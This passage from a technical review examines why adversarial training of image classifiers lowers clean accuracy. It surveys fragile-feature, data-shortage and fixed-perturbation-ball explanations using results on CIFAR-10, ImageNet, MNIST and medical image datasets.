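A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust, or fragile. A feature can be robust at one budget and fragile at another. In the example above, each weak number has a correlation of 0.03 with the label, and perturbations can make this negative once ε exceeds 0.03. The strong number's correlation is 0.9 and stays positive until ε reaches 0.9.

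To find out whether fragile features help to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only fragile features matched the labels. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they gave all pictures from the same original class the same wrong label. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled in both versions. They then trained a new network on each version and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

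| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing, because a network that had learned the visible content of those pictures would call every dog a cat and score close to zero. The networks must instead have learned faint patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs.

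Not every successful attack uses predictive but fragile features. Crawford and colleagues altered pictures in ways that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and called these alterations adversarial bugs. Networks trained on the altered pictures reached only 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, so the alterations contained almost nothing useful. A training method called sharpness-aware minimisation made bugs rarer and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but left the fragile features as fragile as before. Earlier work had found that this method does not reduce clean accuracy, as the fragile-feature view predicts, since removing bugs takes away no evidence about the label.

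Adversarial training changed the features. It took an average L∞ change of 0.013 (about 3/255) to manipulate the features used by ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.051 (13/255) for adversarially trained ones.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out how the reliance on fragile features declines as the budget grows, for two classes with Gaussian data and an L2 attacker. Their classifier weights each direction by the class mean there divided by the variance it has learned. Up to a certain budget, adversarial training learns the correct means but exaggerates the variances. If the true variance in a direction is s, the classifier learns

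s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4)

where c grows with ε. Suppose the class means are ±1 in one direction, with variance 1, and ±0.2 in another, with variance 0.01. Ordinary training gives these directions weights of 1 and 20, and clean accuracy is 98.7%. At c = 0.1 the weights are 0.84 and 1.46, and clean accuracy falls to 90.8%. The classifier has largely given up the precise but easily altered direction.

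### Medical images

A fragile feature may be predictive but redundant with the robust features, in which case losing it would not lower accuracy. Measuring the loss in accuracy requires comparing, on the same data, networks that use all features, mainly robust ones and only fragile ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues made this comparison in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026), using five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST) and chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST). They trained the robust networks using TRADES with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and repeated Ilyas and colleagues' random-label experiment for the fragile features. All their figures are balanced accuracies, which give each class equal weight.

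On PathMNIST, the ordinary network reached 88.55% accuracy, the adversarially trained one 76.08%, and the one trained on fragile features alone 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. On OctMNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 82.90% to 72.60%. Across the five datasets, the drop in accuracy ranged from 2 to 12 points. On PneumoniaMNIST, fragile features alone gave 81.62%, close to the adversarially trained network's 83.68%, so the images that each kind of feature can classify must overlap heavily.

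The adversarially trained networks had accuracies between 57% and 74% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the others scored practically zero. They also did better on four of the five datasets when the test images had noise, blur, altered contrast or other corruptions. On OctMNIST, the adversarially trained network averaged 60.90% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 27.72% for the ordinary network. Fragile features therefore seem to help mainly when the test images match the training images in source and quality.

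Raising the budget to 8/255 slightly lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks on every dataset, which fits the view. The results for the networks trained on fragile features fit it less well. A larger budget makes more features fragile, so these networks should have had more to learn from, but their accuracy rose slightly on some datasets and fell by more on others. Mouton and colleagues show this comparison as a bar chart, so the exact changes are hard to read.

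### Which ImageNet pictures a robust network gets wrong

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, which had a clean accuracy of 69.8%, with ResNet-18s adversarially trained at three L2 budgets. For each budget, they counted the unaltered test pictures that only one of the two networks classified correctly.

| Training budget (L2) | Clean accuracy | Only the ordinary network right | Only the robust network right |
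|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 20.5% | 3.9% |

Fragile features should matter most for pictures that only the ordinary network classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 1, using a filter to remove fine detail from these pictures. The ordinary network's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 23.7%. On pictures that both networks had classified correctly, its accuracy after filtering was 85.1%. The difference suggests that the network needed fine detail for the first group, but the filter used on the second group was milder, and those pictures are probably easier to begin with.

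When Zhang and colleagues cut 2% from the edges of each picture and enlarged the rest, about a quarter of the pictures left this group and others took their place. The ordinary network's advantage may therefore depend on details that a small geometric change can disturb. If so, a network that stops using those details should be less sensitive to such changes, contrary to the claim about augmentation directions.

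The last column shows that the robust network was right and the ordinary one wrong in 4% to 5% of pictures, which complicates the fragile-feature view. For the ResNet-50, filtering out fine detail corrected almost a third of these errors, so fragile features can mislead as well as help. Some of the disagreement in both columns would occur between two ordinary networks with different random starting weights.

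### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, distinguish between cross-class and class-specific features among those that survive an attack. A cross-class feature is one that several classes share, such as wheels, which separate cars and trucks from frogs but not from each other. A class-specific feature, such as a deer's antlers, belongs to one class.

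Wei and colleagues measured how much a network uses the same features for different classes. They recorded how much each feature in the layer before the output contributes to the score of the correct class, and averaged these contributions over attacked pictures of each class. They then computed the cosine similarity between every two classes and added up the positive values, so a higher total means more sharing. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at the epoch with the best robust accuracy and at the end of training.

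| Training budget | Similarity, best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Similarity, last epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 47.8% | 9.0 | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 38.7% | 8.7 | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 31.3% | 8.4 | 28.1% |

Networks trained at larger budgets used fewer shared features even at their best, and all three lost most of them by the end. A simplified model with three classes offers an explanation. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two, and every feature present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Wei and colleagues proved that training stops using the shared features above a certain budget, while it keeps the class-specific ones at every budget up to μ/2. Working through their loss function puts the threshold at

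ε₀ = ½ (μ − σ/√π)

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training drops the shared features at a budget of about 0.36 but would keep the class-specific ones up to 0.5. The thresholds differ because a shared feature helps against only one of the two rival classes. The loss depends on the rival with the higher score, and therefore on the weaker of the two shared features in each input.

Robustness does not require giving up shared features in this model. Wei and colleagues also proved that using them always makes the right class more likely to outscore a given rival class under attack. Minimizing the training loss at a large budget still removes them, so adversarial training can discard useful features that are not fragile in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

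These results concern robust accuracy and may or may not apply to clean accuracy. Ordinary networks had similarity scores much lower than the highest scores of adversarially trained networks, although Wei and colleagues measured the ordinary networks on clean pictures. The loss of shared features therefore cannot easily explain why ordinary networks are more accurate, but it could explain some of the differences between networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255.

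### The objection that real classes are far apart

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires an attacker who can turn an input from one class into a plausible input from the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this is possible in four image datasets by measuring the distance from each training picture to the nearest one of a different class. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair was 0.212 apart in L∞, or 54 colour levels. Perturbation balls around the two pictures would not overlap until the budget exceeded 27/255, more than three times the customary 8/255. The smallest distance was 0.737 in MNIST, against a usual budget of 0.1, and 0.180 in Restricted ImageNet, against 0.005. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094, against 0.031. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicate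 or very noisy pictures.

If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at any budget below r. One such classifier computes the distance from an input to every class and picks the nearest. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

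The artificial data in the theorem do not meet this condition. Because x₁ is sometimes wrong and Gaussian values are unbounded, inputs from the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to the task.

Their measurements are strong evidence against the claim that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable on these datasets at the usual budgets. They do not rule out closer pairs among pictures outside the datasets, but such pairs must be rare. Tsipras and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues both point out that a weaker version of the fragile-feature view is still tenable. Even where a perfect robust classifier exists, fragile features may be easier to learn in ordinary training, and a network that has to do without them may not learn adequate replacements.

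### Existence does not make a classifier small or learnable

Separation is a weak condition. Any two different photographs are usually far apart in L∞, because they only need to differ greatly in one colour value. Randomly assigned labels would probably still give well-separated classes, even though there would be nothing to learn. Constructing the classifier in the proof also requires every picture that could belong to each class. With only a training set, the closest substitute is to copy the label of the nearest training picture, which works badly for photographs.

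Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that robust classification can require a very large network even when a simple one suffices for ordinary classification. They place points on a grid in all but one of d coordinates, with neighbours 2ε apart. Each point's label depends on whether its last coordinate is slightly above or slightly below ½. An ordinary classifier can use that coordinate alone. An attacker can erase the tiny difference, so a robust classifier has to store the label of almost every grid point. Ten coordinates and ε = 0.05 give 10⁹ points. For some arrangements of labels, a network's size must grow exponentially with d to avoid substantial robust error.

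Photographs are far more regular than an arbitrary pattern of labels on a grid, so this worst case may not describe them well. If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with k instead of d, and k may be small (around ten for handwritten digits). Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that a network with only slightly more weights than there are training examples can be both accurate and robust if the data are well separated and of high quality, the budget is small, and the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. They constructed such a network, so the proof does not show that training would find it.

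Another explanation for fragility is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share directions in its activations. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attackers exploit this sharing by nudging many overlapping features at once. Adversarial training reduced the overlap in small artificial networks, and indirect measurements on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet suggested the same effect. With less overlap, a network of fixed size has room for fewer features, so a larger network might recover some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

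Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested which features an adversarially trained network drops. The inputs had 30 strong features and 70 thirty times weaker, and the network had to reconstruct them all from 20 hidden units. It dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This matches the fragile-feature view, but the task did not involve classification, and leaving out such weak features hardly affects the reconstruction.

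Real networks can often fit the training pictures with no visible conflict between accuracy and robustness. One of Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classified 99.8% of clean training pictures correctly and 93.5% of attacked ones. On test pictures the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Li and colleagues proved that a moderately large network is enough to fit attacked training data, with the number of weights growing roughly in proportion to the number of examples times the number of inputs. Being both accurate and robust is harder on new pictures, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes much of this difficulty to the amount of training data.

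## The view that the accuracy cost comes from too little data

Even if some classifier is both accurate and robust, a limited set of training pictures may not be enough to find it. Many networks fit the same training pictures perfectly but disagree about new ones. Adversarial training narrows the choice to networks whose predictions also stay the same throughout the perturbation ball around each training picture. The network it selects can be less accurate on unaltered pictures, even though narrowing the choice should help, since the correct classifier also meets this requirement. If too little data causes the drop in clean accuracy, the drop should shrink as the training set grows.

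### How a correctly labelled example can raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that this can happen in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. In their setup, the labels contain no noise, and the true weights give zero error with or without an attack. If several sets of weights fit the training data, the method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

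Their simplest case has three inputs and the true rule y = x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. It fixes the third weight at 1 but gives no information about the other two, so the method sets them to zero and learns (0, 0, 1).

We can now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1. It can serve as an attacked copy of the original example because the change between them, (1, 1, −1), doesn't affect the label. The first two weights must now sum to 1. The smallest such pair is ½ and ½, so the method learns (½, ½, 1).

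Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each input varies in the test data. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of x₁ and x₂, and the inputs are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of weights w is

λ₁(w₁ − 1)² + λ₂w₂²

When λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, the added example halves the error, from 1 to 0.5. When λ₂ is 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. The learned weights are closer to the true ones in both cases, but part of the remaining mistake has moved to x₂, where it costs ten times as much. For true weights θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, the added example raises the error exactly when

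λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

which here means λ₂ > 3λ₁.

The general theorem splits the effect of added data into a benefit and a possible cost. Let v be the part of the true weights that the added data supply and u the part that is still missing. Then

error before − error after = vᵀΣv + 2uᵀΣv

where Σ contains the average products of the inputs. In the example with λ₂ = 10, the first two entries of v are (½, ½) and those of u are (½, −½). The benefit is 2.75 and the other term is −4.5, so the error grows by 1.75. Added data cannot raise the error if they determine all the weights. One more correctly labelled example, such as (1, −1, 0), would do this and bring the error to zero.

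Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the same effect by fitting a smooth curve to points on a staircase. With few points, ordinary fitting gives a straight line that follows the overall rise. Adding copies of the points, moved slightly sideways at the same height, makes the curve flat around each point, but the curve then loses the overall shape and becomes very inaccurate where data are sparse.

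The three-input example can also produce the pattern in the claim about augmentation directions. After training on the added example, the rule no longer responds to the attack's change, (1, 1, −1), but its weight on x₂ has risen from 0 to ½. Like an object's position in a photograph, x₂ varies widely without affecting the label. A shortage of data could therefore make a network more sensitive to shifts, so both explanations could be correct. The example shows only that this is possible, since a different added point would have changed the rule differently.

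### Robust self-training

In robust self-training, an ordinary network learns from labelled pictures and then labels extra, unlabelled ones. A new network then trains robustly on both sets. Other researchers had proposed the method to improve robust accuracy, and Raghunathan and colleagues showed that it can also protect clean accuracy.

In the linear setting, the method uses only weights that fit the labelled data and whose predictions stay the same under the allowed changes. Among these, it selects the weights whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary rule's. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, its clean error is never higher than the ordinary rule's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

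In the example with λ₂ = 10, the first two weights must again sum to 1, but the method now minimises w₁² + 10w₂² because it can estimate how widely x₂ varies from the unlabelled inputs. This gives w₁ = 10/11 and w₂ = 1/11, with an error of about 0.09.

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 500,000 unlabelled photographs. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack.

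| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Ordinary self-training is the fair baseline for the last two rows because it uses the same extra photographs. By this comparison, the gap in clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points with PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 points with TRADES. The plain PGD figures match those of Mądry and colleagues' original network, so differences in the training set-up may account for some of the gain.

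In a more direct test, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on smaller portions of CIFAR-10 and found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the number of labelled images grew. With small perturbation budgets, robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training at every training-set size. They suggest that the gap could vanish with unlimited data, but this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested. They also describe concurrent theoretical work in which the gap first widens and then narrows as data increases, and never closes if the budget is large enough to change the correct answer.

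Raghunathan and colleagues found that training against moderate rotations and shifts slightly raised clean accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%. They used rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image, and trained on the worst of ten random combinations for each image. Accuracy under the worst combination rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised clean accuracy further, to 95.8%, and worst-combination accuracy to 75.1%. The large drop that Kamath and colleagues saw when they combined PGD with random rotations is therefore probably due in part to their use of rotations through the full circle and to PGD itself.

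### The sample size that robustness requires

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples robust accuracy requires in a simple case. The two classes are clouds of points centred on θ and −θ in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ has a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example x is enough for 99% clean accuracy, with y·x as the weights. Over a wide range of L∞ budgets, 99% robust accuracy requires roughly

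n ≈ ε²√d

examples, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. With fewer, no learning algorithm of any kind can do appreciably better than guessing under attack.

The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. The effects of this noise largely cancel out on a clean input but add up under an L∞ attack, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. Averaging n examples reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ε², and doubling the perturbation budget ε quadruples it.

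This helps explain why larger budgets are harder to train for, but does not by itself explain the loss of clean accuracy. In this model, averaging more examples improves robustness without harming accuracy. Explaining the loss requires something like Raghunathan and colleagues' mechanism, in which fitting attacked examples makes the classifier less accurate on other inputs.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the inputs. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every input value is 1 or −1, much as most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to 1 or −1 before classifying undoes a small attack, and one example is then enough. Adding a similar rounding step to a network also greatly reduced the amount of MNIST data it needed to be robust.

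Adding some kinds of training examples can make a classifier less robust. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves this for a simplified classifier trained adversarially on a mixture of normal and hard examples. Adding more hard examples raises the classifier's clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers its robust accuracy.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

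With very few examples, adversarial training can lower even robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) proved this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* for attacks that target the information about the class. In their model, the first coordinate of each input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so its sign still identifies the class after an attack.

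If there are fewer examples than noise inputs, the noise also happens to separate the two classes in the training set. Training looks for the rule with the widest margin and uses both sources of separation. It weights the true signal and the noise in the ratio

(r − 2ε) : 2γ

where γ describes how well the noise alone separates the training examples. With r = 12 and a training budget of 4.5, the signal's part falls from 12 to 3 while the noise's part stays the same. The rule therefore relies more on accidental patterns that do not recur in new data. Clarysse and colleagues proved that the error rises steadily with the training budget, whether the test inputs are attacked or clean.

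They found the same effect with photographs of land birds and water birds that they pasted onto other backgrounds. One attack brightened or darkened only the bird, and another added motion blur to it. With 20 training pictures, a larger training budget increased the error under both attacks. The attacks changed slightly fewer of the network's answers, but this gain was smaller than the increase in errors on unaltered pictures. With 50 pictures, adversarial training already helped against blur.

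Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training with ordinary L∞ and L2 balls improved robust accuracy even with few examples. Those attacks alter pixel values throughout the image, while the attacks in their own experiments concentrate on the object. The experiments therefore show a risk in training against occlusion, blur and lighting changes more than they explain the usual CIFAR-10 results.

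### A limit on being best at both

More data can make a classifier both more accurate and more robust without removing the conflict between the two. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) studied how quickly ordinary and robust excess error can fall as the number of examples grows. Excess error is the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs. A minimax rate is the fastest decline in excess error that any method can guarantee for every data distribution in a given family. They proved that, for a range of attack radii, no method attains the minimax rates for both ordinary and robust error.

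The worked case has a single input and an attack radius of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The best guarantee shrinks like n^(−1/2) for ordinary excess error and like n^(−3/8) for robust excess error. A method that keeps the best ordinary rate can guarantee a robust rate of only n^(−1/3). For a million examples, ignoring constant factors, the two robust guarantees are about 0.006 and 0.010. Their ratio grows very slowly, as n^(1/24).

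The conflict comes from small regions where the more likely label switches. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and label A is more likely everywhere except in an interval of width 0.1, where label B is more likely by ten percentage points. Without an attack, a classifier that always answers A misclassifies 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% more of the inputs than necessary. Answering B inside the interval avoids these errors, but an attack with a radius of 0.02 can then change the classifier's answer for every input within 0.02 of either edge, which is 8% of all inputs.

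In the worked case, both excess errors still go to zero as data grow, because the attack radius shrinks too. The theorem therefore does not rule out one method becoming nearly perfect by both measures, and the conflict is over how fast the errors shrink. But if the radius r stays fixed, some robust excess error remains in the worst case, even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. With the same smoothness as in the worked case, it is of order r^(3/4) for the most robust method and r^(1/2) for one that keeps the best ordinary rate. At r = 0.01, these are about 0.03 and 0.1, again ignoring constants, and more data would not close the gap between them.

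This is weak evidence about photographs, because a minimax result concerns the hardest distributions in a family, and a method may still do well on both counts for a particular distribution. The result also assumes that inputs fill the whole space and allows the correct label to be uncertain. However, Yang and colleagues found that the classes in common image datasets are far apart compared with the usual perturbation budgets.

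### Generated images and larger networks

On CIFAR-10, training on large numbers of generated images has considerably reduced the clean-accuracy gap. The images come from a diffusion model that was itself trained on CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compared results for different amounts of generated data. It also tested adding alignment, which trains the classifier's representation to resemble the diffusion model's. All the networks in the table were trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at the same budget. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer.

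| Network | Generated images | Alignment | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | No | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | Yes | 89.2% | 57.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | No | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | No | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | No | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | No | 92.2% | 66.4% |
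| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | No | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | Yes | 95.1% | 72.0% |

Bunzel gives 96.0% as the clean accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. The gap for this network is therefore 4.6 points with one million generated images and 3.6 points with 20 million. The larger run also lasted three times as many epochs, so the extra images may not account for all of the difference. The ordinary network was trained without generated images, and adding them might have improved its accuracy too.

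These gains only partly fit the data-shortage view. The diffusion model was trained on photographs that were already available to the classifier, so its images add no new observations. They may help by showing the classifier how images vary, as unlabelled inputs do in robust self-training. Alignment raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points without any generated images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone evidently leaves some of the dataset's information unused.

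Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the returns from scale more systematically. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the formula

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. The most efficient approach was to increase N and D at about the same rate. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. It doesn't predict a limit for clean accuracy, because the fitted loss combines performance on clean and attacked images.

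Clean accuracy has nearly levelled off among the largest WideResNets. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, on 500 million samples and reached 93.7%, only 0.4 points above the WideResNet-70-16 in the table, which used 50 million generated images. The vision transformer did better than either with 50 million, so the plateau may be due more to the WideResNet design than to a limit of the data.

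The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training photographs per class as CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues report 68.3% clean accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained with one million generated images. Bunzel lists 80.8% for the ordinary network, more than 12 points higher. A shortage of data would widen the gap, but so might the many CIFAR-100 classes that look alike.

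Generated images helped on ImageNet too. Adding four million of them raised clean accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4% for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B and from 73.8% to 74.7% for a vision transformer. According to Bunzel's figures, the average gap between published robust ImageNet networks and the best ordinary model of the same year fell from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024. Better architectures and training methods contributed to this decline.

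Scale also helps against changes outside any small perturbation ball. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style, and needed no access to the network's weights. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the share of successful attacks, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop. The two effects are hard to separate because larger models tended to have more training data. Some models trained on smaller but carefully selected datasets did better than models trained on far more data.

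Zimmerli and colleagues did not measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so their results are only indirect evidence about the gap. The CIFAR-10 results are more relevant. They show the gap shrinking by smaller and smaller steps, with no evidence yet that it will reach zero. In 2020, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* left open whether enough unlabelled data would remove the trade-off completely, and the later scaling studies have not settled it. Those studies also kept the perturbation budget fixed at 8/255 when training on CIFAR-10, so it is unknown whether more data would reduce the much larger losses in clean accuracy at 16/255.

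## The view that a fixed perturbation ball is the wrong training target

More data and larger networks bring a classifier closer to the minimum of the adversarial training objective, but the objective itself may be wrong. It puts a ball of the same size and shape around every training picture and requires the classifier to give that picture's label to everything inside the ball. Some pictures lie much closer to another class than others do, and two changes of the same length can affect a picture very differently. If a fixed ball is the wrong target, even a classifier that minimised the objective would make avoidable mistakes on unaltered pictures, and a larger budget would add to them.

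### How the best boundary moves

Suppose each input is a single number and two classes, A and B, are equally common. The density of A falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to zero at x = 2. The density of B rises in a straight line from zero at x = 1 to ½ at x = 5. A classifier answers A below a threshold t and B above it. Without an attack, the best threshold is the point where the densities are equal:

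(2 − t)/2 = (t − 1)/8, so t = 1.8

An attacker with budget ε can push an A input over the threshold if it lies above t − ε, and a B input if it lies below t + ε. Raising t slightly protects the A inputs near t − ε and exposes the B inputs near t + ε. The best threshold under attack therefore satisfies

density of A at t − ε = density of B at t + ε

which gives t = 1.8 + 0.6ε.

| Budget ε | Best threshold under attack | Its clean error | Its error under attack | Error under attack if t stays at 1.8 |
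|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.8% | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 6.1% | 22.5% | 28.1% |

At ε = 1, the best robust rule labels every input up to 2.4 as A, although no unaltered A input lies above 2. It therefore mislabels the unaltered B inputs between 2 and 2.4. More data would not correct these mistakes, because the rule is already the best one for the objective. The threshold moves because A's density is steeper than B's where they cross, and it would not move if the slopes were equal. The best robust rule would also lose no clean accuracy if a gap wider than 2ε separated the classes, and Yang and colleagues found such gaps in common image datasets at the usual budgets.

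### A limit on the distance between the two boundaries

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved how far the boundary can move in any number of dimensions. They compare the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, the best one for unaltered inputs, for two classes and with no restriction on the classifier's form. They measure the Hausdorff distance, which is small when every point that one classifier assigns to a class lies close to a point that the other assigns to it. Within any bounded part of the input space, and for ε up to 1,

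distance ≤ C₀√ε if the Bayes boundary has corners

distance ≤ C₁ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

The theorem holds for a ball in any norm, under these conditions:

- The class densities are continuous, and near the boundary they change at a limited rate.
- Data can occur everywhere, so the two densities are never both zero.
- The gap between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.
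- The boundary has no infinitely sharp spikes.

Corners move further because adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty of ε per unit of boundary length. Cutting off a corner at a depth r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces the penalty by about εr. The inputs misclassified by the cut add about r³ to the loss. These two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε. Heuristic calculations for a corner and a circle suggest that neither rate can be improved.

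Clean accuracy falls less than one might expect from these distances, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the boundary. If the boundary is smooth, the misclassified strip has width of order ε and the class densities inside it differ by order ε, so the extra clean error is at most of order ε². In the one-number example, the extra error is 0.056ε² until the threshold reaches 2.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and ε = 8/255, that is 0.999, compared with 0.18 for √ε. Both figures omit constants that depend on the data and are unknown for photographs. The finite-data version of the theorem also needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, which is 10¹⁵ for only ten dimensions and ε = 0.1. The theorem therefore describes the target of training much better than it describes a network trained on 50,000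 images. It confirms that the target changes with the budget and that the harm must be slight when the budget is small enough.

### When the ball contains another class

In the one-number example, an attacked input keeps its true class, but a large ball around a picture can contain pictures that people would assign to a different class. Let ε*(x) be the length of the smallest change to picture x that would make people classify it differently. If the training budget exceeds ε*(x), training teaches the network to give x's label to pictures of another class. Tramèr and colleagues studied this fault, called excessive invariance, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

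A budget below ε*(x) avoids the fault but can leave the network vulnerable to larger changes that people would ignore. Replacing the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same size is imperceptible, so no single L2 budget is right for both.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST. They altered 100 digits to resemble the closest training digit of another class, within a fixed L∞ budget, and asked 40 people to label the results. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 21 of the digits at a budget of 0.3, and for 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand at 0.4, 88% of them met the same threshold.

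One network had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a perturbation budget of 0.4. It kept the original answer for 96% of the automatically altered digits, but it matched people's labels for only 63% of them and for 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof is correct, but it uses the original label as the correct answer even where people see a different digit.

Among networks trained with PGD, those with larger budgets agreed with people less often on digits whose class had changed. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an ordinary network. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack improved agreement, but networks trained at large budgets still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

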